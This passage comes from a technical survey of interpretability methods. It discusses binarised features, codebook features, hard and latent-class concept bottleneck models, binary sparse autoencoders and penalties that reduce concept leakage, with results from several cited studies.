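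Missing labels are harder to deal with. NeuronLens can't find a range for a concept that nobody has labelled, and Clustered Compositional Explanations will describe that range with the best formula it can build from labelled concepts. Network-wide lists of labels are never complete, but a feature's values can show that a label is missing. If only "red wing" has a label, the birds with red wings form two clumps on $z$, at 2/3 and 1. A researcher can then compare examples from the two clumps and notice that the beaks differ. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) aims to remove the fixed list of concepts. Its visual comparison with the fixed-list method covers the top range of 20 neurons, where ordinary naming methods already work best.

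Finally, it often helps to examine several features together before dividing any of them into ranges. Barez and colleagues note that models sometimes encode concepts as directions or low-dimensional surfaces in a layer's values, which one can find only by analysing the whole layer. For example, clustering $u$ alone in the rotated pair $u$ and $v$ from earlier would produce four ranges with a correct formula for each, but weighted sums of the two units give $a$ and $b$ directly. Dividing a feature into ranges is useful only when no such direction separates the concepts.

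When directions fail, one can combine conditions on several features. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) does this for sparse autoencoders by describing a concept as the inputs on which a chosen set of features are all active. One feature may cover several unrelated concepts, while the complete pattern of active and inactive features may fit too few inputs to be useful. A chosen set lies between these extremes, and its size can vary by concept. However, the paper counts a feature as active whenever its value is above zero, which would treat all three nonzero levels of $z$ alike. Ranges would distinguish them, but the number of combinations would grow as quickly as in NeuroRule. With five ranges each, even four features have 625 combinations, many of which would have too few examples to interpret.

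## Training features to take only two values

A feature that can only be 0 or 1 has no ranges of values to match to different concepts. A threshold at 1/2 turns the levels 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 of the feature $z = (2a+b)/3$ into 0, 0, 1 and 1, so the feature now equals $a$, "red wing". It no longer contains $b$, "curved beak", so the network must compute $b$ in another unit or do without it.

A different threshold would keep a different bit, such as "at least one of the two" or "both". Without concept labels, nothing ensures that the bit that is kept represents a concept anyone would name.

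### Penalising middle values

One way to get two values is to add a penalty to the training loss for every value in between:

$$z(1-z), \qquad 0 \le z \le 1.$$

The penalty $z(1 - z)$ is 0 at $z = 0$ and $z = 1$ and largest at $z = 1/2$. Its slope is $1 - 2z$, which is 1/3 at $z = 1/3$ and −1/3 at $z = 2/3$. Gradient descent therefore moves 1/3 down to 0 and 2/3 up to 1, unless the task loss depends on $b$ strongly enough for its gradient to outweigh the penalty's.

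*Learning Neural Network Architectures using Backpropagation* (2015) applies this penalty to gate parameters, not to features, but two of its remarks also apply to features. The penalty works only if something keeps the values between 0 and 1. After training, the values are still real numbers close to 0 or 1, so later layers could use the small differences that remain. Only a threshold at test time removes these differences, and accuracy falls if the network relies on them.

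Small differences raise the binarising penalty more than they raise an ordinary concept loss. The earlier unit trained on $a$ also encodes $b$ by using the values 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 1. Its average squared error is 0.005, while its average binarising penalty is 0.045. Halving the shift from 0.1 to 0.05 cuts the squared error to a quarter but the penalty only to about half. A small enough shift still adds little to either.

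If no concept label fixes the feature's scale, training can also lower the penalty by shrinking the feature. Dividing $z$ by 10 puts all four levels between 0 and 0.1 and lowers the average penalty from 0.111 to 0.046. The next layer can undo the change with weights ten times as large, so it can still recover $b$.

Older penalties on hidden units have this loophole in a stronger form, because they aim for values near 0 and not for two values. *Representation Learning* (2012), a review of the field, lists several, including the sum of the outputs and $\log(1+h^2)$ for each output $h$. Another pushes a unit's average output $\bar h$ towards a small target such as $\rho = 0.05$ by adding

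$$-\rho \log \bar h - (1-\rho)\log(1-\bar h).$$

The average of $z$ is 0.5, so $z/10$ meets this target exactly and still has four levels. At test time, these methods use the real values unchanged.

Wu, Lin and Tang (2015), in *Adjustable Bounded Rectifiers*, changed the unit itself. For an input $y$, their unit outputs

$$f(y) = \min\big(\max(ky + 0.5,\ 0),\ 1\big),$$

a ramp whose slope $k$ the network learns. Adding $-\log|k|$ to the loss rewards steeper ramps. If $y = z - 1/2$, a slope of 1 reproduces $z$, and a slope of 3 already gives 0, 0, 1 and 1. At test time a step function replaces the ramp. Wu and colleagues also tried treating each value as a probability and penalising its entropy. This generally worked, but they found it hard to choose the strength of the penalty for each layer.

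They trained in two phases, first with a weak reward for steepness and then with a strong one. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, an ordinary network got 75.4% right. Thresholding its last-layer features after training reduced this to 38.0%, and retraining the final classifier on the thresholded features raised it only to 62.4%. Their own network reached 75.8% with a fully binary last layer. A network can evidently learn during training to do without middle values in one layer, even though an ordinary network depends on them heavily.

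Making every layer binary reduced accuracy more. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, accuracy was 43.3%, compared with 55.1% for the ordinary network. Doubling the size of the layers raised the binary network's accuracy to 49.5%. This gain would be expected if distinctions that one unit can no longer encode must be encoded by other units, although a larger network is also more accurate without binarisation.

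### Noise

Noise can make middle values useless to later layers without any penalty. Salakhutdinov and Hinton used it in semantic hashing, a method that gives each document a short binary code so that similar documents have similar codes. During training, the unit outputs

$$h = \sigma(y + \varepsilon), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal N(0, s^2),$$

where $\sigma$ is now the S-shaped sigmoid function and $\varepsilon$ is fresh random noise. To output 1/3 or 2/3, the unit needs an input of about −0.69 or 0.69. With $s = 2$, even the best reader of the noisy output would confuse these two levels 36% of the time. Inputs of −8 and 8 are much safer, because the sigmoid is nearly flat there and the output stays close to 0 or 1 whatever the noise does.

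The network could spread the four levels out, for example to inputs of −24, −8, 8 and 24, so that the noise would rarely confuse them. But the outputs for 8 and 24 differ by only about 0.0003, and a later layer would need weights in the thousands to use that difference. The noise therefore removes $b$ only in combination with the flat ends of the curve and a limit on the weights. At test time, one turns off the noise and applies a threshold.

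### Hard thresholds with straight-through gradients

A third option is to apply the threshold from the first training step onward. The later layers then never receive a middle value, and the feature behaves the same way during training and at test time. But a step function has zero slope everywhere except at the jump, so gradient descent gets no signal about how to change the unit's input.

A *straight-through estimator* keeps the step when computing the output but uses a different slope when computing gradients. A common choice is the slope of the sigmoid:

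$$h = H(x), \qquad \frac{\partial h}{\partial x} := \sigma(x)\big(1-\sigma(x)\big).$$

With $x = z - 1/2$, the output is 0, 0, 1 and 1 from the start. The gradient is deliberately wrong. Raising $z$ from 0 to 1/3 doesn't change the output, but the estimated slope is nonzero. This error lets training move inputs across the threshold, but it can also make training unstable.

### Gumbel-Softmax sampling

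Instead of applying a threshold, a unit can treat its value as the probability $p$ of being on and draw a random 0 or 1. For a unit with two values, *Gumbel-Softmax* sampling replaces this draw with

$$s = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\left[\log\frac{p}{1-p} + \log\frac{u}{1-u}\right]\right),$$

where $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1 and $\tau$ is a temperature. The value $s$ exceeds 1/2 with probability exactly $p$, and the lower the temperature, the closer $s$ is to 0 or 1. Because $s$ changes smoothly with $p$, ordinary gradients work. Many implementations round $s$ to 0 or 1 for the later layers and use the smooth version only for the gradient.

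If $p = z$, the unit is on in none, a third, two thirds or all of the draws. One draw then contains only 0.35 bits about $a$ and 0.08 bits about $b$, whereas $z$ contains a full bit about each. Keeping $b$ in the feature makes each draw a less reliable signal of $a$, so training on a task that needs $a$ pushes $p$ towards 0 and 1. At test time, one can threshold $p$ or average the predictions from many draws, though the two methods are not equivalent.

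### Codebooks and features as points

A codebook makes a whole layer discrete. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, replaced a layer's list of values $h$ with a sum of a few fixed vectors, called codes, from a large learned collection:

$$h \;\to\; \sum_{i \in S} e_i, \qquad S = \text{the } k \text{ codes } e_i \text{ with the highest } \frac{h\cdot e_i}{|h|\,|e_i|}.$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which depends on direction but not length. In both training and testing, each code is either in the sum at full size or absent. Tamkin and colleagues added these codebooks to already trained networks, then trained the networks further using straight-through gradients.

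If a layer contained only $z$ times a fixed direction, the three nonzero levels would all point the same way, so they would get the same code. If the layer also has a constant component, so that its values are $(1, z)$, the four levels point in directions of 0, 18, 34 and 45 degrees. With $k = 1$, four codes can then stand for "neither", "curved beak only", "red wing only" and "both", each covering one range of values of $z$. With $k = 2$, the network could instead learn one code for each concept.

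Tamkin and colleagues argue for treating features as points rather than directions. A single direction can hold several features, because a linear layer can assign a different output to each range of values, as in the earlier example with four bird species. A point is either present or absent, so it can hold only one bit. It has no intermediate values, such as 0.52, to interpret, and someone activating it doesn't have to choose a strength.

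Their clearest test used sequences generated by a machine with 100 states, which the network received only as strings of digits. Codes identified individual states with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best neuron at the same recall. Swapping one state's codes for another's in the relevant layers made the network predict as though the machine were in the other state.

The loss in performance depended on how many codes could be active. With one code per codebook in both types of layer, 64% of the network's generated transitions were valid, compared with 96% with 128 codes and 97% for the original network. In a language model with 410 million parameters, codebooks in the attention layers with $k = 8$ reduced next-token accuracy from 50.5% to 46.7%, about the level of an ordinary model with 160 million parameters. Some codes still responded to several concepts, as any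 two-valued feature can.

### Why hard concepts lose accuracy

Restricting each feature to two values usually makes a concept bottleneck model less accurate, though it seems an obvious way to prevent leakage because the labels determine which bit each feature should hold. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives two reasons for the loss of accuracy.

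The labelled concepts may not contain everything the task needs. If the task depends on $b$ and only $a$ has a label, a soft unit trained to predict $a$ can also carry information about $b$, but a hard one can't. The other reason is that the usual model predicts each concept separately. Suppose it is unsure whether an animal has fur or scales and gives each a probability of 1/2. If the two values are drawn independently, the animal has both a quarter of the time and neither a quarter of the time. The final part of a soft model can learn what such a pair of probabilities means, while the final part of a hard model has to make predictions from these impossible combinations.

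Their hard model trains its final part on true concepts and predicts by averaging over draws of the concepts:

$$p(y \mid x) = \mathbb E_{c \sim p(c\mid x)}\big[\,p(y \mid c)\,\big].$$

For a single concept with probability $p$, this equals $(1-p)\,p(y\mid 0) + p\,p(y\mid 1)$, a straight line in $p$. The probability still affects the prediction, so the model is not completely hard. But moving $p$ from 0.03 to 0.08 can change the predicted probability of an answer by at most 0.05, whereas a soft model can magnify the same difference with a large weight. A straight line also can't go off, on, off and on, which reading $b$ from $z$ would require.

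To handle related concepts, Havasi and colleagues predict them one after another, each from the image and all the concepts drawn so far:

$$p(c \mid x) = \prod_{k} p(c_k \mid x, c_1, \dots, c_{k-1}).$$

This *autoregressive* predictor can give "scales" a probability near zero once it has drawn "fur". The tests used the bird photographs and hospital records. For the hospital records, the task was to predict a warning score from 0 to 15 using 22 concepts such as "severe fever". "All concepts right" is the share of cases in which the model got every concept correct.

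| Model | Hospital: all concepts right | Hospital: score right | Birds: all concepts right | Birds: species right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 35.6% | 48.0% | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 32.1% | 47.9% | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 38.7% | 46.6% | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 41.0% | 48.5% | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The model in the second row almost never predicted all of a bird's concepts correctly, yet it identified the species 82% of the time. The autoregressive model nearly matched it on species and did far better on concepts.

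The bird comparison probably makes the hard models look better than they are. Their final part had two layers, while the soft models' final part was linear. Preprocessing had also replaced each bird's concept labels with the majority vote for its species, so all birds of a species had identical labels. An autoregressive predictor can therefore do well by learning 200 complete lists of attributes, one per species, and getting every concept right is almost the same as getting the species right. Labels that vary from bird to bird would be a harder test.

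#### A side channel for missing concepts

For information that no labelled concept covers, Havasi and colleagues add a *side channel*, a set of extra two-valued units without labels. This gives $b$ somewhere to go other than the unit for $a$. Their *completeness score* measures how much the labelled concepts cover on their own:

$$C = \frac{I(y;c)}{I(y;c,x)}.$$

$C$ is 1 when the image adds no information about the answer beyond the labelled concepts. If the task is "both present" and only $a$ has a label, $a$ provides 0.31 of the 0.81 bits needed to determine the answer, so $C$ is 0.38.

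With groups of concepts removed from training, hard models with a side channel matched the accuracy of jointly trained soft models. Koh and colleagues had worried that a side channel might encode the answer and make human corrections pointless. On the hospital data, corrections worked as well as in a model trained on all concepts, but on the bird data they were less effective when training had included only one or two groups of concepts. The models can also predict without the side channel by averaging over its likely values given the labelled concepts.

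The side channel keeps other information out of the labelled units, but the extra units may have no meaning that a person can recognise. Training also takes longer. On the hospital data, one pass through the training set took 24 seconds for a soft model, 173 seconds for the autoregressive model, and 309 seconds for the autoregressive model with a side channel.

#### Latent classes

Predicting concepts in a fixed order makes corrections awkward, because a person may correct a late concept that should change the model's view of an early one. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, avoids the order by assuming that each image belongs to one of $K$ hidden classes, each with its own typical combination of concepts:

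$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k(x) \prod_j p_{kj}(x)^{c_j}\big(1-p_{kj}(x)\big)^{1-c_j}.$$

Here $\pi_k(x)$ is the probability of class $k$ and $p_{kj}(x)$ is the probability of concept $j$ within that class. With one class for furry animals and one for scaly ones, the model can assign probability to both classes and still never sample fur and scales together. When a person confirms "fur", Bayes' rule raises the probability of the furry class, and the probabilities of all the other concepts change with it. The final part of the model receives only 0s and 1s, and training uses Gumbel-Softmax samples with straight-through gradients.

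| Task accuracy | Soft | Hard | Latent class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 67.5% | 67.3% | 72.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 69.6% | 68.8% | 71.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 39.3% | 38.0% | 40.0% |

Using hard values reduced accuracy only slightly here, and modelling the relations between concepts more than made up for it. The hidden classes seem to be the reason, since reducing their number from 200 to one on CIFAR-100 lowered accuracy from 40.2% to 35.8%. The gain was even larger when concepts were corrected. After five corrections, the latent class model identified 96.9% of the birds, compared with 76.8% for the ordinary hard model.

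#### The shuffled-label test

The hidden classes depend on the image, so they could be a new source of leakage. To check this, Park shuffled the concept labels across the training images and retrained each model. Each image received the complete list of concepts from a random image, so the list contained no information about the image or the answer. A model that predicts only through its concepts should then do no better than chance.

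On CIFAR-100, where chance is 1%, the latent class model and the ordinary hard model both scored 1.0%. A model that describes the relations between concepts with a bell-shaped distribution scored 5.0%. A *label-free* model, which gets its concept values from an existing image-and-text model and passes them on as real numbers, scored 65.3%, about the same as with its proper labels. Its accuracy evidently didn't depend on those numbers meaning anything.

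The result for the hard models probably depends on sampling as well as on having only two values. With shuffled labels, the best prediction for a concept that half of the images have is always 0.5. A jointly trained unit could output 0.49 for some images and 0.51 for others, which would raise the concept loss by only about 0.0003 bits. A threshold at 1/2 would turn these outputs into 0 and 1, so the unit could pass on a full bit about the answer. If the unit's value were drawn at random instead, it would be 1 either 49% or 51% of the time and would pass on almost nothing. Thresholded units can therefore pass on information about the answer when a concept is hard to predict, even though they have only two values.

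### How many more features two-valued bottlenecks need

If each displaced concept needs its own unit, two-valued bottlenecks should be larger than continuous ones. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) compared the two directly in *AnyBottle*. They built a bottleneck by adding features from a sparse autoencoder one at a time until a simple predictor came close to an ordinary network, the teacher. They did this once with continuous feature values and once with only 0 and 1.

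| Dataset | Features, two-valued | Features, continuous | Accuracy relative to teacher, two-valued | Accuracy relative to teacher, continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette (10 varied classes) | 90 | 34 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| Dogs-10 | 89 | 37 | +0.3 | −1.8 |
| Machines-15 | 141 | 110 | −0.9 | +0.3 |
| Mixed-20 (animals and machines) | 79 | 76 | −1.2 | −0.3 |
| Flowers-102 | 335 | 166 | +0.7 | +1.1 |
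| ISIC-7 (skin lesions) | 465 | 447 | −4.6 | −2.2 |

Continuous bottlenecks needed fewer features on all six datasets. On three of them, the two-valued bottleneck was at least twice as large, and on the other three, the difference was within the variation between runs. Continuous bottlenecks were also more accurate on every dataset except Dogs-10, where the two-valued bottleneck was more accurate by about two percentage points.

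Replacing four-level features like $z$ with separate units for $a$ and $b$ would exactly double the size of a bottleneck. The larger differences are therefore compatible with shared features, but they don't show that the continuous features were shared. A continuous value can also represent how strongly or confidently the network detects one thing, and replacing it may take several two-valued features.

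### Binary sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders for language models have many features that are easy to name from their highest values and much less so from their lower ones. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, tried to solve this by removing the difference. Their encoder keeps the $k$ highest values, as some ordinary autoencoders do, and then sets every positive one to 1:

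$$\hat y = W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{Binarise}\big[\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}})\big] + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

They trained with a straight-through gradient, mostly on a language model with 135 million parameters. Most of their networks were *transcoders*, which predict a component's output from its input instead of rebuilding the input. They used Paulo and colleagues' method to score descriptions of the features.

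On average over features, the binary versions scored at least as well as the continuous ones in every layer and for every $k$. But replacing the original component with the binary versions raised the language model's prediction error more than replacing it with the continuous ones. Some binary features were also extremely frequent. In one layer, the most frequent was active on more than half of all tokens, while no continuous feature was active on more than 10%. The descriptions of these frequent features tended to score badly.

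An ordinary average of feature scores gives equal weight to a feature active on half of all tokens and one active on 1%, even though the first affects the network 50 times as often. When Quirke and colleagues weighted the scores by frequency, the continuous versions did slightly better.

#### Did the information move?

Quirke and colleagues suggest that training pushed the information from low feature values into the frequent features. They think this supports the view that one can move polysemanticity but not eliminate it, although they say they can't prove this.

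The first part is plausible. With $z$ reduced to $a$, the autoencoder has to encode the missing $b$ elsewhere to rebuild the activations well. But the experiments show only that the frequent features appeared, not what they contain. A sum of several fixed vectors, each on or off, can also approximate a graded quantity that changes from token to token, such as the overall size of the activations. If the frequent features do this, they would be like the digits of one number, hard to name individually but not a mix of unrelated leftover information.

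One could test the hypothesis by checking whether the frequent binary features predict each continuous feature's value on the inputs where it is active. Quirke and colleagues did not run this test, but they did group binary features by interpretability score, with roughly equal total activity in each group, and measure the effect of removing each group. Apart from two groups with very high scores, all had nearly the same effect on the model's error. So the poorly described features do contain something useful, but the experiment does not show where it came from.

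The trade-off in the smaller model may not be general, though the evidence is thin. In a single run on a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the binary version scored higher on both tests even after weighting, with 0.80 against 0.66 on one and 0.70 against 0.67 on the other.

#### A binary autoencoder without a fixed number of active features

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, report a more favourable result. Their autoencoder also uses a step function and a sigmoid gradient, but it doesn't limit how many features can be active on a token. It penalises each feature according to how often it is on within a batch. If that share is $\bar h_i$, the penalty is

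$$-\sum_i \bar h_i \log_2 \bar h_i,$$

together with a second penalty when features switch on and off together. For a feature that is on half the time the first penalty is 0.5, and for one that is on 1% of the time it is 0.07. In their measurements, the binary features had no long tail of very frequent ones, while ordinary autoencoders did. Very frequent features are therefore not an unavoidable result of binarisation.

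Cho and colleagues see no significant extra loss of information compared with other autoencoders, but the reconstruction errors they report for Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters are less reassuring.

| Model and layer | Binary | Continuous, top $k$ values | Continuous, standard (ReLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, layer 5 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| 1B, layer 9 | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.0002 |
| 1B, layer 11 | 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.01 |
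| 1B, layer 14 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.00003 |
| 3B, layer 20 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.006 |

The binary version was somewhat worse than the top-$k$ version in every row. Compared with the standard version, its error was about 30 times as high in layer 9 and more than 1,000 times as high in layer 14. The standard version may have used many more active features, so the comparison isn't entirely fair, but "no significant difference" understates the gap.

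The difference in design probably explains much of the contrast with Quirke and colleagues. Without a limit of $k$ active features, an autoencoder can make up for lost strength values by switching on more features for a difficult token, and the binary autoencoder did use more distinct features than the top-$k$ version in four of the five layers. Its descriptions also had lower average scores in those four layers. In layer 11, for example, the binary version used 5,464 features with an average score of 0.36, while the top-$k$ version used 3,417 with an average of 0.44. Cho and colleagues say the scores are lower because their method finds more complex features.

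The two projects also treat frequent features differently when scoring. Cho and colleagues rank active features by how unusual their current value is, using $\log_2|h_i - \bar h_i|$. A feature that is on 1% of the time gets about −0.01 when it is on, close to the maximum of 0. A feature that is on half the time always gets −1, so it rarely ranks high enough to influence the scores. Quirke and colleagues' frequency weighting gives these features the most influence. No experiment has compared the two designs on the same model with the same scoring.

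### Graded concepts

Many concepts vary by degree, and forcing them into two values loses information. Tamkin and colleagues, who treat features as points, raise this objection to their own approach, using sentiment as an example. They reply that a network can represent different degrees with different codes, or by activating several codes at once or at neighbouring words, and that their models still predict text well.

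Whether two-valued features are readable depends on how the network divides a graded concept among them. Suppose a radiologist grades the narrowing of a knee joint from 0 to 3. Three two-valued features could stand for "at least 1", "at least 2" and "3", and each would have a clear name. Two features would be enough if they held the binary digits of the grade, but the second would then be on for grades 1 and 3 and off for 0 and 2. Pressure to use few features favours the digits, although people would find the thresholds easier to interpret. Quirke and colleagues suggest mixing binary and continuous features and letting the data determine the proportion, so that concepts that really are graded could have continuous features and need neither encoding.

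Cho and colleagues try another compromise, called more-bit decoding. They group the binary features into sets of $C$ and, before decoding, combine each set into one number with the same formula as the earlier code for $k$ concepts. For $C = 2$ the number is $(2h_1 + h_0)/3$, just like $z$. In layer 11, the reconstruction error fell from 0.011 with one bit to 0.0077 with two and 0.0066 with four. The number of features in use fell from 5,464 to 2,841.

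This design keeps the individual bits available, so nobody has to infer them from ranges of values. But both bits in a pair multiply the same decoder direction, one with twice the weight of the other. This suits two digits of a single graded quantity much better than two unrelated concepts, and the training objective doesn't ensure that a pair encodes a single quantity. Cho and colleagues also interpret the combined number instead of the separate bits, so anyone naming these features still has to check whether the four levels represent increasing amounts of the same thing.

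## Training each feature to carry only its own concept

Features with only two values can still fail to match the concepts people want to find. Suppose $a$ is "red wing", $b$ is "curved beak", and a bottleneck has two such features. One holds "$a$ xor $b$", which is 1 when exactly one of the two concepts is present, and the other holds $b$. Together they determine both concepts, since $a$ is present exactly when the two features differ. But if the concepts are independent and each occurs in half of the inputs, the xor feature alone gives no information about either concept.

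A lossless code for two concepts in two binary features gives each of the four combinations of concepts its own pair of feature values, so there are $4! = 24$ such codes. Only 8 of them give each concept its own feature, because there are two ways to assign the concepts to the features and each feature can use 1 for either presence or absence. In the other 16, one of the features is the xor of the two concepts or its negation. For $k$ concepts in $k$ binary features, $2^k\,k!$ of the $(2^k)!$ codes give each concept its own feature.

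| Concepts | Lossless binary codes | Codes with one concept per feature | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 | 8 | 1 in 3 |
| 3 | 40,320 | 48 | 1 in 840 |
| 4 | about 21 trillion | 384 | 1 in 54 billion |

All of these codes give the same task loss if the later layers can decode them. Selecting the few that people can read therefore requires either concept labels or an assumption about how concepts behave in the data.

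### Removing everything except the labelled concept

Concept labels rule out the xor feature, because it doesn't predict $a$, but they still allow $z = (2a+b)/3$, which predicts $a$ perfectly. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* therefore also requires the unit's value to be predictable from its concept. The resulting networks are called *Minimal Concept Bottleneck Models*.

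Formally, the aim is to minimise $I(z_j; x \mid c_j)$, the information that unit $j$ gives about the input $x$ when one already knows its concept $c_j$. This is hard to compute, because the true distribution of the unit's values for each concept value is unknown. The variational approach replaces it with a chosen distribution $q(z_j \mid c_j)$, which gives an upper bound:

$$I(z_j; x \mid c_j) \;\le\; \mathbb E\Big[D\big(p(z_j \mid x)\,\|\,q(z_j \mid c_j)\big)\Big].$$

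Here $D$ measures how far the unit's distribution for a particular input lies from the chosen one. Each unit outputs a value $\mu_j(x)$ plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and $q$ is a bell curve of the same width centred on a target $t(c_j)$. The target is 3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent. With these choices, $D$ is just half the squared distance between $\mu_j(x)$ and the target, so the training loss becomes

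$$L_Y + \beta \sum_j L_{C,j} + \gamma \sum_j \big(\mu_j(x) - t(c_j)\big)^2.$$

If we rescale the four levels of $z$ to −3, −1, 1 and 3, the targets for $a$ are −3 and 3. The levels "neither" and "both" therefore have no error, while "curved beak only" and "red wing only" each have a squared error of 4. The penalty moves −1 to −3 and 1 to 3, so $z$ still encodes $a$ but no longer encodes $b$.

Without noise, the unit could keep $b$ as a tiny shift around each target, as it can with the ordinary concept loss. The noise reduces the information that a shift of 0.1 either way carries about $b$ to only about 0.007 bits. For small shifts, the usable information and the penalty both shrink with the square of the shift, so a strong enough penalty can outweigh the benefit of any shift.

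The penalty also doesn't penalize natural correlations between concepts, because it excludes information that the unit's own label already provides. Corrections no longer need the percentile convention, because the targets define what "yes" and "no" mean.

The paper tests this by withholding labels for some properties that matter to the task. In the table, leakage is how much the bottleneck reduces uncertainty about those properties beyond what the true concepts do, as a percentage of the total uncertainty.

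| Dataset | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, weak penalty | Leakage, strong penalty | Task accuracy, ordinary | Task accuracy, weak penalty | Task accuracy, strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (objects) | 28.1 | 10.7 | 0.0 | 99.9% | 92.7% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (objects in a room) | 18.1 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 100% | 100% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5 | 18.0 | 17.6 | 73.8% | 72.4% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 77.6% | 78.3% | 73.5% |
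| Animals | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 91.1% | 90.6% | 88.7% |

On the two sets of generated objects, the strong penalty removes the leak completely, and task accuracy falls to about the level of models that pass on only hard concept values. This drop is expected because the labelled concepts barely determine the answer on these datasets. Concept accuracy hardly changes on any dataset.

With the weak penalty on Shapes3D, leakage is only 2.5%, yet the model always classifies the shape correctly. The labelled concepts alone would allow only about 30% accuracy, so the bottleneck must still contain nearly everything about the shape. The leakage figure covers only the withheld properties, floor and wall colour, so a low score doesn't rule out leakage about the task itself. The units may have encoded the shape directly.

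On CIFAR-10, even the strong penalty removes very little. One likely reason is that some images are ambiguous. If an image leaves a 70% chance that a concept is present, the value with the lowest expected squared error is 1.2, rather than 3 or −3. Images that are ambiguous for different reasons get different middle values, and the later layers can use these differences. According to the paper, complete removal remains difficult on varied datasets.

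The weak and medium penalties also gave the best results of all the methods when people corrected concepts on CIFAR-10 and the birds, especially when they corrected only some of the concepts. In ordinary models, correcting several concepts could even increase the error. On the animals, where there was little leakage to remove, all methods performed about equally.

### Penalising all information about the input

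Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, use a similar penalty with a different target. They penalise all the information that the concept values contain about the input, including information about the concept itself. For a unit labelled $a$, if the input determines $a$, this total splits into two parts:

$$I(x; z) = I(a; z) + I(x; z \mid a).$$

For the four-level feature, this is $2 = 1 + 1$ bits. Minimal models penalise only the last term, so raising the penalty does not push the unit to drop $a$. Penalising the total puts pressure on both terms, and then only the concept and task losses keep $a$ encoded in the unit.

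The task loss also discourages removing $b$. Suppose the task depends on $b$ and no other unit encodes $b$. With the penalty weight of 0.5 that Galliamov and colleagues use, dropping $b$ lowers the weighted penalty by half a bit but raises the task loss by a full bit, so the best solution keeps $b$ in the red-wing unit. This method therefore mainly removes information that the task doesn't need.

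That may be why it improved accuracy where the minimal models lost some. For a jointly trained soft model on the birds, species accuracy rose from 70.8% to 72.7%, and the Oracle Impurity Score fell from 4.69 to 2.01. On aPY, a more varied set of photographs, accuracy rose from 79.7% to as much as 86.0%. On the animals, changes in accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 0.3.

Galliamov and colleagues also replaced some of the bird concepts with random ones. With the real concepts, average accuracy over a series of corrections was 54% for the ordinary model and 66% for the regularised one. With 64 random concepts, it fell to 32% and 31%. The regularised model's larger drop suggests that it relied more on the concepts.

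It is less clear that the penalty works for the stated reason. Galliamov and colleagues estimated the information flow and found that the concept values of some ordinary models contained less information about the input than those of the regularised versions. They suggest that ordinary models compress too much and discard useful information. But where the regularised versions ended up with more information, the penalty can hardly have helped by reducing it. The regularised versions also needed a slightly different, probabilistic architecture, which may account for some of the improvement. Varying the penalty weight gave inconclusive results.

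### Using a leakage score as a training loss

Training can also penalise measured leakage directly. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) squares the concepts-task leakage score and uses the result as a loss. It removes the score's cut-off at zero, so the loss also penalises a unit that contains less information about the task than its concept does.

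The information is estimated by placing a small bell curve on each data point and adding up the curves, because sorting values into bins would give no usable gradient.

Like the score, the loss detects only information that helps with the task. If the task depends only on $a$, the unit $z$ can still encode $b$ without penalty.

The width of the bell curves also limits what the loss can detect. For example, the earlier unit hides $b$ by using the values 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 1. With 128 inputs, the standard rule that Moreau and colleagues use would make the curves about 0.18 wide, nearly twice the gap that encodes $b$. The estimate would blur the two levels, but a later layer could still distinguish them.

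Their other change slightly increases this risk in principle. They replace the final linear layer with a *Kolmogorov–Arnold* layer, which applies a learned curve to each concept value and adds up the results. This is meant to let the final layer compute more itself, so that the concept units have less to compute. But the curves consist of straight pieces, so one could be exactly the zigzag that recovers $b$ from $z$.

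Both changes reduced leakage. On news articles with photographs, the new layer lowered the task leakage score from 0.208 to 0.145. The leakage loss lowered it from 0.279 to 0.075 and reduced accuracy by about 0.2 points. Leakage between concepts also fell, although the loss does not target it. Moreau and colleagues had expected this because units with more task leakage also tended to share more information with each other.

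The complete method had the lowest task leakage in seven of eight comparisons. The exception was the comparison on 15 bird species with the larger of two image models, where independent training leaked less (0.025 against 0.045) but was also much less accurate (72.3% against 85.3%). These low scores are fairly weak evidence, because training directly minimised task leakage. The tests in which people corrected concepts are better evidence. On the news data, only the complete method kept improving as people corrected more concepts.

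### Concepts without labels

Without labels, training has to rely on an assumption that distinguishes real concepts from arbitrary codes. Two common assumptions are that concepts are statistically independent and that few are present at a time. The table compares the correct code, $(a, b)$, with the scrambled code, $(a \text{ xor } b,\ b)$, under each assumption.

| How the concepts occur | Independent features: correct code | Independent features: scrambled code | Average number of active features: correct code | Average number of active features: scrambled code |
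|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, each in 50% of inputs | yes | yes | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Independent, each in 10% of inputs | yes | no | 0.2 | 0.28 |
| Each in 50% of inputs, equal to each other in 80% | no | yes | 1.0 | 0.7 |

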